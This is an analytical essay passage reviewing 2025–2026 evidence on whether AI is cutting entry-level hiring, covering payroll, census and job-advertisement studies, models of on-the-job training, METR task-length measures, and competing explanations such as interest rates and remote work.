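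On average, exposure had no relation to wage growth after autumn 2022. The picture changed when Davis let its effect vary with the experience premium. He compared occupations one standard deviation apart in exposure, a typical gap between an average occupation and a more exposed one:

| Experience premium | Difference in wage growth with higher exposure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 percentage points lower |
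| Median (40%) | 0.05 points lower, not distinguishable from zero |
| 90th percentile | 0.2 points higher |

The differences are small but in the direction the theory predicts. Average wage growth across these occupations was about 2.2 percentage points faster than its pre-pandemic trend, so exposure made little difference to pay. Munis (2026), in *Gen Zers are paying the price for lack of experience*, reported in Fortune that wage growth was negative for fast-food cooks, ticket agents and dry cleaners. But Davis estimated only that exposure is associated with slower wage growth in occupations where experience adds little to pay, and cooks have hardly any exposure.

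Davis also noted that employment in the computer systems design industry fell by 5 per cent after late 2022, while total US employment grew by about 2.5 per cent. Yet average weekly wages in the industry rose by 16.7 per cent, more than twice the national increase. He argued that if AI were simply replacing workers, both employment and wages should fall.

A change in who is employed could explain part of this. Suppose a firm employs eight experienced people on 140 each and two beginners on 100, for an average of 132. If the beginners leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises 6 per cent to 140, although nobody has had a raise. The effect is larger where the experience premium is larger, which is also where Davis found that exposure goes with faster wage growth. Unless his wage figures follow the same people over time, some of the apparent reward for experience may come from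 having fewer juniors in the average. That would still fit the claim that AI is taking beginners' work, but it would weaken the claim that experienced workers are gaining from it.

### How juniors pay for their training

If employers hire fewer juniors now, they will have fewer experienced workers later. Graduates usually start with simple tasks and slowly learn the rest. Davis thinks firms will find this career path too expensive "at least in the short run", though they can't keep people off it forever.

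Training juniors becomes expensive when AI takes over simple tasks, because juniors cover the cost of their training by doing those tasks. The economist Gary Becker argued that a firm won't pay to teach skills that a rival could use, because the rival can hire the worker away as soon as the training ends. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano, describes how employers get around this. A law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for contract review by a first-year lawyer, so it recovers the cost of training during the training itself. Garicano's co-author Luis Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that in the same bargain, the master trains the apprentice and, for a while, pays less than the apprentice's work is worth. If AI can review the contracts, the junior has little left to offer in return for training.

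Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, worked out that the bargain's survival depends on a single ratio. In the current version of the paper, this is the output of a fully trained worker divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number, about 2.72, training juniors is at least as profitable as before AI. If it is below that, the employer has less knowledge left to sell to the junior, the training period shrinks, and further advances in AI could end the arrangement.

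Suppose a novice who can just beat the AI produces 100 units a day and a fully trained worker produces 300. The ratio is 3, and the career is safe. If AI improves until a novice has to produce 150 to beat it, the ratio drops to 2 and the career is at risk, even though the trained worker's output hasn't changed. But if the same AI also raises the trained worker's output to 450, the ratio returns to 3. Juniors' prospects therefore depend on how much AI helps fully trained workers, as well as on how many junior tasks it can do. Davis's experience premiums don't show which occupations pass this test, because they compare pay rather than output, and in this model employers pay juniors less than they produce.

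A less obvious danger in Ide's model is that juniors keep their jobs but learn from worse teachers. Experts in the model hire novices for the routine tasks that machines can't do, and each novice learns from one expert and later becomes an expert with the same level of skill. Imagine that the best lawyer in a city trains four juniors, and that software then takes over half of their work. The lawyer now needs only two juniors, and the other two go to a weaker lawyer who couldn't previously afford to hire. Just as many juniors have jobs, and total output is higher, but the best lawyer trains two of the next generation instead of four. Over generations, this slows the spread of good practice and therefore economic growth.

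Novices would pay to stay with the best expert, since they would earn more later. But they have no savings, and a bank won't lend against knowledge it can't seize or verify. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable, and their wages can't fall below zero. Ide shows that automation can therefore leave current and future generations worse off overall, even though it raises output at first.

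If the software instead saves the expert's own time, the expert can take on more cases and more juniors, and good practice spreads faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the pessimistic case better, but admits that nobody has yet tracked where displaced juniors go. Anecdotally, some graduates are taking jobs at mid-sized firms that used to struggle to attract them. Youth employment figures would not show this kind of harm, because these graduates still have jobs.

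Munis reports that IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring, including for software developers, and that its head of human resources expects the companies that hire beginners now to be the most successful in three to five years. One company's plan doesn't solve Becker's problem, because rivals that train nobody can later hire the people IBM has trained.

### Longer and longer tasks

The models of Ide and of Garicano and Rayo start with AI doing the simple tasks and experts doing the rest. Hinton expects AI to move beyond simple tasks quickly, because the tasks it can complete keep getting longer.

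Hinton took his estimate of the pace from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures the length of its tasks, which mostly involve software, by how long they take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. METR (2026) wrote in January that its original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so Hinton quoted the rate correctly.

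Progress has since been faster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra, who works at METR, put the horizon at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. She didn't take the twelve-hour figure literally, because the plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few tasks that long, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

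In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, gives the doubling time as four months. It attributes that pace to the original plot, but METR gave seven months for that plot, so the four-month figure presumably describes the more recent trend.

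Hinton expects AI to manage month-long software projects, which take about 167 working hours, just under four doublings from twelve hours. Starting in early 2026, the horizon would reach that length in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months, or in spring 2027 if it doubles every four.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for doubtful figures on how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in those figures could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all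 about as difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early progress was therefore less impressive than it looked, but the leading models passed that range long ago.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than workplace tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measure with internal OpenAI and Google figures on the length of research tasks their models complete. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times too long. Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

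Even if these measurements are greatly overstated, they suggest that routine work is not the only work exposed. A software task that takes an expert twelve hours is not mundane in the way answering a letter is. A computer can usually check the results of such tasks. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best when a program can tell whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check. This helps explain why programmers have the highest observed exposure although their work is varied and well paid.

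Newer exposure scores are meant to account for this. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) first screens out tasks that require a physical presence, then rates whether AI could learn each remaining task by reinforcement learning, using methods that exist or could plausibly exist within five years. Anthropic's measure still relies on ratings from 2023, which assumed a language model that could take in only 2,000 words at a time and had no access to recent facts. Many tasks that scored 0 then might score higher now.

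AI is still much weaker at work where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness protects experienced workers in particular, because a model that completes a day's work half the time is of little use without someone who can tell when it has succeeded. A graduate who has never done the work often can't. If AI learns to tell as well, tacit knowledge will give experienced workers as little protection as textbook knowledge gives graduates now.

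## Hiring of young workers in exposed occupations

If AI competes with beginners and helps experienced workers, employment in exposed occupations should fall among young workers but not among older ones. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed data on this. The three Stanford University economists use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, and their August 2026 version covers data up to June.

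### Payrolls up to June 2026

ADP's clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms with records for every month since January 2021, which left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into fifths by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners and construction labourers, and the most exposed includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers. The researchers then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

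The study found no general loss of jobs. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Hinton expects exposed occupations to shrink compared with the rest. Their slower growth is consistent with this, but they were still growing.

Among people aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 1,000 young people who worked in the more exposed occupations in November 2022, there were about 890 in June 2026. If their numbers had kept pace with those in the less exposed occupations, there would have been about 1,100. The study's headline figure of 19 per cent is the shortfall between 890 and 1,100.

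Of the 210 missing workers, 110 represent an actual decline and 100 represent growth that didn't happen, so the 19 per cent figure is not a fall in employment. The more exposed occupations employed about 57 per cent of 22- to 25-year-olds at the start, so growth elsewhere nearly made up for their losses. Total employment in this age group fell by 2 per cent, while it grew in every older group.

Among workers aged 35 to 49, by contrast, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared only the most and least exposed fifths and found a gap of 18 percentage points in employment growth for ages 22 to 25. The gap was about 5 points for ages 26 to 30, too small to distinguish from zero, and there was no clear gap for anyone older. Young women were affected more than young men because more of them work in exposed occupations.

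### How the estimate has changed

The first version, in August 2025, put the relative decline at 13 per cent, using data up to July. ADP Research reported at the time that employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs had fallen by 6 per cent. Two more months of data raised the estimate of the relative decline to 16 per cent. That was still the latest figure when Fortune reissued its article in January 2026. Slides that Brynjolfsson and colleagues presented on 29 January also used data up to September.

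The estimates of 13 and 16 per cent came from a regression that compared more and less exposed young workers within the same firm, so staff cuts across a whole firm weren't counted as an effect of exposure. The new version leads with a simple comparison of growth rates, which the authors say "requires no modeling choices". On that measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and has widened by four percentage points in the eleven months since. Comparing the headline figures would wrongly suggest an increase of six points.

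The regression was also sensitive to changes in the data. About 30 per cent of the records have no job title, and for the new version the authors filled in many of the missing occupations from the same worker's other records. They also improved the matching of occupations to exposure scores. When they reran the regression with the original rules for selecting firms, the decline in the most exposed fifth was about 5 per cent, which is less than half the earlier estimate and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The decline in the next fifth was about 12 per cent and statistically significant. The new headline figure is easier to check, but it no longer controls for problems at individual firms. The gap also shrinks when the authors account for the share of graduates in each occupation.

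### Fewer hires

Employment in an age group can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire when a worker first appeared at a firm, and a separation when a worker left, voluntarily or not. Both have become less common since 2022 at every age. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure, so departures can't explain the gap in employment between the two groups. Hiring can explain it, because the two groups' hiring rates diverged after 2022.

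Firms have to keep hiring to maintain the number of young people they employ. For example, a firm that hires only 22-year-olds might have 40 employees aged 22 to 25, ten of each age. Ten of them turn 26 every year, so the firm needs ten recruits a year to keep the number at 40. If it hires nine a year instead, it will have 36 young employees after four years, a fall of 10 per cent, although nobody has lost a job. The people it would otherwise have hired don't appear in its records because they never worked there.

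Ma's January article repeated a forecast that layoffs would rise. Anyone who watched only layoffs would have missed most of what these payrolls show.

### Automation, experience and pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguished automation from complementary use using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Accountants and receptionists ranked high for automation, and chief executives and registered nurses for complementary use. Employment of young workers fell in the occupations with the most automation, but the occupations with the most complementary use were among the fastest-growing.

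The authors then estimated the effects of both kinds of use together. In occupations one standard deviation higher in automation, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for ages 22 to 25 and about 4 points lower for ages 26 to 30, with much smaller differences for older workers. Complementary use had no clear association with growth among young workers, but was associated with about 2 points more growth for ages 41 to 49. The authors consider this their most direct evidence of how AI might be affecting jobs. However, the usage data come from conversations with one company's chatbot, and a conversation that counts as automation may save a worker an hour without replacing anyone.

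They also tested whether experience protects workers, by having a language model score 7,514 job titles for codified (textbook) knowledge and tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this pattern was no longer statistically clear after they adjusted for the share of graduates. Older workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and this pattern remained after the same adjustment. The evidence that experience protects workers is therefore stronger than the evidence that relying on textbook knowledge exposes them.

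Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries, adjusted for inflation, followed similar trends at all ages and levels of exposure. The study also tracks people who stayed at the same firm, a check that Davis's wage averages needed. Their pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations, whatever their age, so experienced workers there don't seem to have gained much. But ADP's base salaries leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relation to exposure, so employers appear to have hired fewer beginners without lowering starting pay.

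### Young health workers

The study's lists of the largest occupations in each fifth show how widely health jobs differ in their exposure.

| Exposure | Health occupations |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | Home health aides, surgical technologists |
| Second | Nursing assistants, paramedics, dental hygienists |
| Third | Registered nurses, medical assistants, radiologic technologists |
| Fourth | Physicians, nurse practitioners, pharmacy technicians |
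| Highest fifth | Medical secretaries, medical records technicians, patient representatives |

Many young people start in healthcare as aides, nursing assistants or nurses. These jobs are in the three fifths of occupations where employment of young workers grew by 10 per cent, though that figure also covers cleaners, cooks and electricians. Health aides are the paper's example of an occupation in the lowest fifth for exposure. Office jobs in healthcare are mostly in the highest fifth, which probably includes the job of Hinton's niece, who answers complaint letters. Very few people qualify as doctors by the age of 25, so data on this age group can't be used to test his argument about doctors.

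Comparing sectors gives better evidence on whether exposure does less harm in healthcare. In professional, information and financial services, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell 23 percentage points behind the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In education, health and public administration, which the authors group together, the gap was only 7 points. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the most exposed young workers in that group even pulled ahead by about 25 points. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of this lead, which is 11 points without the weights.

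Hinton expects demand for healthcare to keep up with productivity, which would lead to something like this. But public funding could have the same effect, and figures that combine hospitals with schools and government offices can't show which of them did the hiring.

### Firms that adopt AI

ADP's records are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't tell which firms had adopted AI. They grouped states by their use of Claude instead. The drop for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations was sharpest, at about 19 per cent, in the states that used Claude most.

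In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), the Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements to study about 281,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters made up 3.7 per cent of the firms but accounted for 16 per cent of the jobs.

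The study sorts jobs by seniority rather than age, so it is closer to what Fortune meant by "entry level". Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms from 2015 to the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9 per cent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing. When Hosseini and Lichtinger instead counted from each firm's first such advertisement, they found a decline of 8 per cent after eight quarters. At adopters, junior jobs in highly exposed occupations also shrank by about 7 per cent relative to junior jobs with low exposure.

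These results seem to conflict with experiments in which AI helps beginners most, which might lead firms to want more of them. In one study of customer support, for example, AI raised productivity by about 14 per cent on average, and more for novices. Hosseini and Lichtinger explain that both findings can be true if AI helps a junior more than a senior with any given task, but most of the tasks it takes over completely are ones that juniors do. Juniors could make up the loss by moving into tasks that seniors used to do. In a sample of 355,013 job advertisements, the researchers found that adopters dropped exposed tasks from their junior advertisements after ChatGPT's release but not from their senior ones, and they found no sign of senior tasks moving to juniors.

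Most of the fall again came from hiring. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than they would have if they had followed the trend at other firms, while junior separations fell by about one. Adopters make about 30 hires per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so four fewer is a reduction of about 25 per cent. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the reduction at about 80 per cent, which is far too high because they divide by 5.06, the average number of junior hires across all firms, and adopters are about five times as large as other firms.

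The smaller figure also fits the fall in employment. An average adopter has about 226 junior employees. Each quarter, four fewer hires and one fewer departure leave it about three juniors short. After six quarters, the shortfall is 18, or 8 per cent.

Junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release and before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped filling posts they expected AI to take over, because not hiring is cheaper than laying people off later. Their data can't confirm this. If they are right, hiring could recover at firms that expected too much of AI. Other firms may have hired some of the juniors that adopters didn't, so the 9 per cent is not an estimate of jobs lost across the economy.

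### Government records and other countries

Official employment records show a similar fall. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, sorted combinations of industry and state into fifths by AI exposure. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the most exposed fifth over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker also attributes the fall mainly to reduced hiring and finds it in most sectors of the economy. Earnings growth slowed only slightly.

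Tucker reports that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the number of hires may still be lower, because the rate is the number of hires divided by the number of employees. If an industry goes from 100 young employees and 20 hires to 88 employees and 17.6 hires, the rate stays at 20 per cent even though hires fall by 12 per cent. A recovered rate would nonetheless suggest that employment was settling at a lower level, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap still widening in 2026.

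Evidence from Europe is more mixed. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues that compared occupations within the same employer. It found that since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 5.5 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of people over 50 had risen slightly. Hosseini and Lichtinger also cite work by Klein Teeselink and colleagues that links AI to falling junior employment in the United Kingdom.

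In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard combined surveys of workers' use of AI with employment records and found no effect on earnings or hours, according to Hosseini and Lichtinger. This is the main contrary result from outside the United States, but firms could hire fewer beginners without changing the earnings or hours of people who have jobs. The American studies also find little change in pay.

| Study | Group | Compared with | Relative fall in employment |
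|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths of occupations | Same ages, other three fifths | 19% by June 2026 |
| Tucker | Ages 22–24, most exposed industries | Less exposed industries | 12% over ten quarters |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Junior jobs at firms adopting AI | Junior jobs at other firms | 9% after six quarters |
| Lodefalk and colleagues (Sweden) | Ages 22–25, highly exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations at the same employer | 5.5% since ChatGPT's release |

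The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Tucker's estimate uses the exposure of whole industries, so it counts a receptionist and a cleaner at the same software company as equally exposed, which probably hides some of the difference between them. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys, so the 19 per cent figure is a poor guide to the whole country. Still, all four studies found a decline among young or junior workers but not among their older or senior colleagues.

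### Growing occupations and missing jobs

Employers report a more positive picture. The Strada Institute for the Future of Work surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters in spring 2026. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46 per cent said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13 per cent said they had reduced it, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). These percentages are shares of employers, so they don't show whether the total number of entry-level hires rose or fell. If 46 firms each hired one more beginner and 13 firms each hired five fewer, there would be 19 fewer hires overall. The survey also covers entry-level jobs of every kind, including those AI can't do.

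The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that 85 per cent of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly in recent years. This too is compatible with the payroll data, in which total employment in the most exposed occupations grew while the number of young people working in them fell.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the organisation RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. They attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

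The figure covers workers of all ages and does not separate jobs by their exposure to AI, so it is weaker evidence about beginners than the payroll study. It also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace. The actual fall since April 2023 is less than half the estimated shortfall.

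## Whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring

Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in technology, finance and professional services. People can do most of the exposed jobs from home, and graduates hold a large share of them. In the payroll records, anything else that hit such jobs after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their 19 per cent gap as an early indicator, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

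To test other explanations, they added controls to their comparison of young people's employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. A control limits the comparison to occupations that are similar in some other way, such as how strongly they react to interest rates. If the gap in growth shrinks, that other factor may explain part of it.

| Control | Remaining gap, ages 22–25 |
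|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 points |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees together | 8.0 points |

Of the three controls, only the share of graduates changes the gap much. The gap is barely distinguishable from zero with that control alone, and indistinguishable from zero with all three.

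### Higher interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and raised them faster than at any time in four decades. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) argues that these increases explain the fall in junior employment better than AI does. Iscenko and Curto Millet are economists at Google, which has a commercial interest in the answer, but they base their argument on timing and on data from 238 million job advertisements.

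Vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. Employment falls later than vacancies because staff leave gradually. By June 2023, almost half of the decline that the payroll data later showed for young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with security guarantees for companies, did not come out until that August. For AI to have caused the early part of the decline, firms would have had to redesign their work around an unreliable chatbot within six months of ChatGPT's release.

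A general hiring freeze also shrinks the youngest age group the most. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65. After a year without hiring, it has no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 is a quarter smaller, while every older group stays the same size because younger workers age into it. In the advertisements, junior and senior vacancies in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, and the junior ones levelled off sooner. If AI were replacing mainly beginners, junior vacancies should have fallen further than senior ones.

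They think higher interest rates hit the occupations most exposed to AI hardest because of the industries those jobs are in. About 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 per cent in the least exposed fifth.

The Stanford economists replied the following month in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used estimates of how employment in each occupation responded to past changes in interest rates, and found that occupations more exposed to AI were, on average, less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. They also split the occupations into two halves by rate sensitivity, and in both halves young people's employment did worst where exposure to AI was highest.

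This reply is weaker than the table suggests. The August paper acknowledges that its estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods. The estimates may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies that depended on investors' money.

The paper's better argument against interest rates as the cause is that rates stopped rising and later fell, but the gap kept widening until mid-2026. Even that isn't conclusive, because if firms cut hiring once, in spring 2022, without restoring it, the group aged 22 to 25 could keep shrinking for up to four years as smaller intakes replaced larger ones. Normal turnover would shorten that period. The effect of a single cut in 2022 should have ended by now, so if the gap widens further in 2027, interest rates will be a much less plausible cause.

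In the February note, the Stanford economists also conceded part of the argument about timing. When they controlled for changes that affected a whole firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they attributed the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. If the effect began in 2024, firms would have had a more realistic amount of time to adopt AI. But that date is uncertain because it comes from the same regression that later proved sensitive to changes in the data.

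### Over-hiring by technology firms

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 before falling steeply. At about the same time, a change in American tax law made developers more expensive in the short run. Firms had been able to deduct research costs, including developers' salaries, in the year they paid them, but from 2022 Section 174 of the tax code made them spread the deduction over five years. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) list the pandemic hiring and the tax change as possible causes, but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the tax change's effect on employment.

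When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, their estimate of the gap hardly changed, and when they left out technology firms, it was only slightly smaller. If over-hiring or the tax change explained the gap, it should have largely disappeared. Both may still explain much of the fall among young developers.

Exposed occupations outside technology also boomed during the pandemic. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. By November 2022, that gain was roughly gone. A correction should have stopped there, but relative employment has since fallen by about another 17 points, for a total fall of about 30.

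### Remote work and outsourcing

Employers who allow remote work may prefer people who already know the job, because beginners learn by watching and asking, which is harder when their colleagues are at home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When the two effects were estimated separately, a large difference (two standard deviations) in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they were estimated together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

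Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same measure of remote work and got a different result, as the table shows. They then applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They concluded that the results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler rely on online profiles and a commercial supplier's coding of seniority, while the payroll study uses workers' ages.

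Two causes that affect the same jobs are also hard to separate. When a regression includes two correlated measures, it tends to attribute some of the less accurate measure's effect to the more accurate one. Job advertisements state whether an employer offers remote work, but an exposure score records only what AI could do. Lambert and Schindler's result may partly reflect this difference in accuracy. The two causes may also work together, since earlier research suggests that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

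Outsourcing is a related possibility, because a firm that lets people work from home may find that someone abroad can do the job for less. But the gap also appears in occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which are both highly exposed to AI. Neither remote work nor outsourcing can therefore be the whole explanation.

### More graduates, or weaker ones

In *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the consulting firm Oxford Economics attributes graduates' difficulties partly to a "supply glut" of people with degrees. The share of Americans aged 22 to 27 with a university education had risen to 35 per cent by 2019.

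A glut of graduates could explain why more of them are unemployed, but it can't explain why the number of young people with jobs in occupations exposed to AI fell in the payroll data. If 120 graduates compete for 100 jobs, 20 go without, but 100 still have jobs. A glut should also push starting pay down, but starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relation to exposure.

The pandemic may instead have left graduates less well prepared. If so, young people's employment should have fallen only in jobs that need a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers are graduates, it grew in those least exposed to AI and fell in those most exposed. In occupations where more than 70 per cent are graduates, however, it fell generally, and exposure made much less difference. This second result fits the AI explanation less well, though few such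 occupations have low exposure, so there is little to compare.

### Why a control for education may hide the effect

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate halves, from about 18 points to 9, when they control for education, which is the most serious statistical weakness they concede. In a second sample, with firms they could follow only from 2021, it drops from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant.

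Controlling for the share of graduates in an occupation can remove part of any effect of AI, rather than only a separate cause. Language models are good at the codified knowledge that universities teach, so the graduate share is partly another measure of an occupation's exposure to AI. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates.

Suppose that AI alone cuts junior employment by 20 per cent among accountants and paralegals and has no effect on cleaners and builders. Comparing accountants with cleaners would show the full 20 per cent fall. Controlling for education would mean comparing accountants with paralegals, who have similar schooling, and would show no effect, even though AI caused every lost job. Both results would be the same if AI had done nothing and pandemic schooling had reduced all graduates' job prospects by 20 per cent. The authors therefore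 treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

Comparing graduates with other graduates avoids some of this problem. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that for new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A general surplus of graduates wouldn't explain why those subjects in particular were affected, but a slump in technology hiring might if many of the affected graduates had studied computing.

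### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues make the most detailed case that the downturn started too early for AI to be the cause. They used unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupational group was claiming benefits. This risk is usually 20 to 80 per cent lower in occupations exposed to AI than in others. The gap shrank sharply from early 2022 and vanished in some quarters after 2022. Most of the change came before ChatGPT was released, and the risk in exposed occupations then levelled off.

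The shrinking advantage also tracked interest rates. When Frank and colleagues allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the Federal Reserve's rate, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. When they did not, ChatGPT appeared to have a large effect. However, rates were high for most of the period after its release, so the data provided little basis for separating the two effects.

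Unemployment claims are also a poor test of what happened to beginners. A new graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim, and the payroll data show a fall in hiring, not a rise in departures. To get around this, Frank and colleagues examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT came out, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had. They were also getting fewer of the best-paid jobs, which suggests a broad problem in the graduate job market.

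The early start shows that something other than AI was reducing opportunities in 2022, but it doesn't rule out a later effect from AI. Frank and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's release suddenly raised public awareness, while the models improved steadily before and after it. Steady improvement would produce a gap that widens over time, without a sudden break in November 2022, and the payroll gap has widened. They consider this consistent with their own findings.

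Two details of the payroll study fit AI better than the alternatives. The losses are in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, not in those where they mostly use it as a helper, and they are smaller among older workers. Employers facing higher interest rates have no reason to treat the two kinds of occupation differently. Outsourcing might explain the difference, since firms can often send abroad the same tasks that workers can hand over to a chatbot.

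### A weaker pattern in national surveys

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also concede that the gap is much smaller outside ADP's records. In the American Community Survey, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell only 2.2 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. The margin of error runs from a 5.5-point gap to a 1.1-point lead for the most exposed fifth. The gap in the ADP data over the same period was 13.2 points. Limiting the survey to full-time employees like those in the ADP sample made almost no difference.

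Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services, so the payroll pattern is unlikely to be specific to ADP's clients, at least for office work. But the ADP sample contains few small firms, and its main results exclude new ones. If some of the missing junior workers went to start-ups, AI might have shifted them to different employers more than it reduced their employment.

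### The mix of occupations

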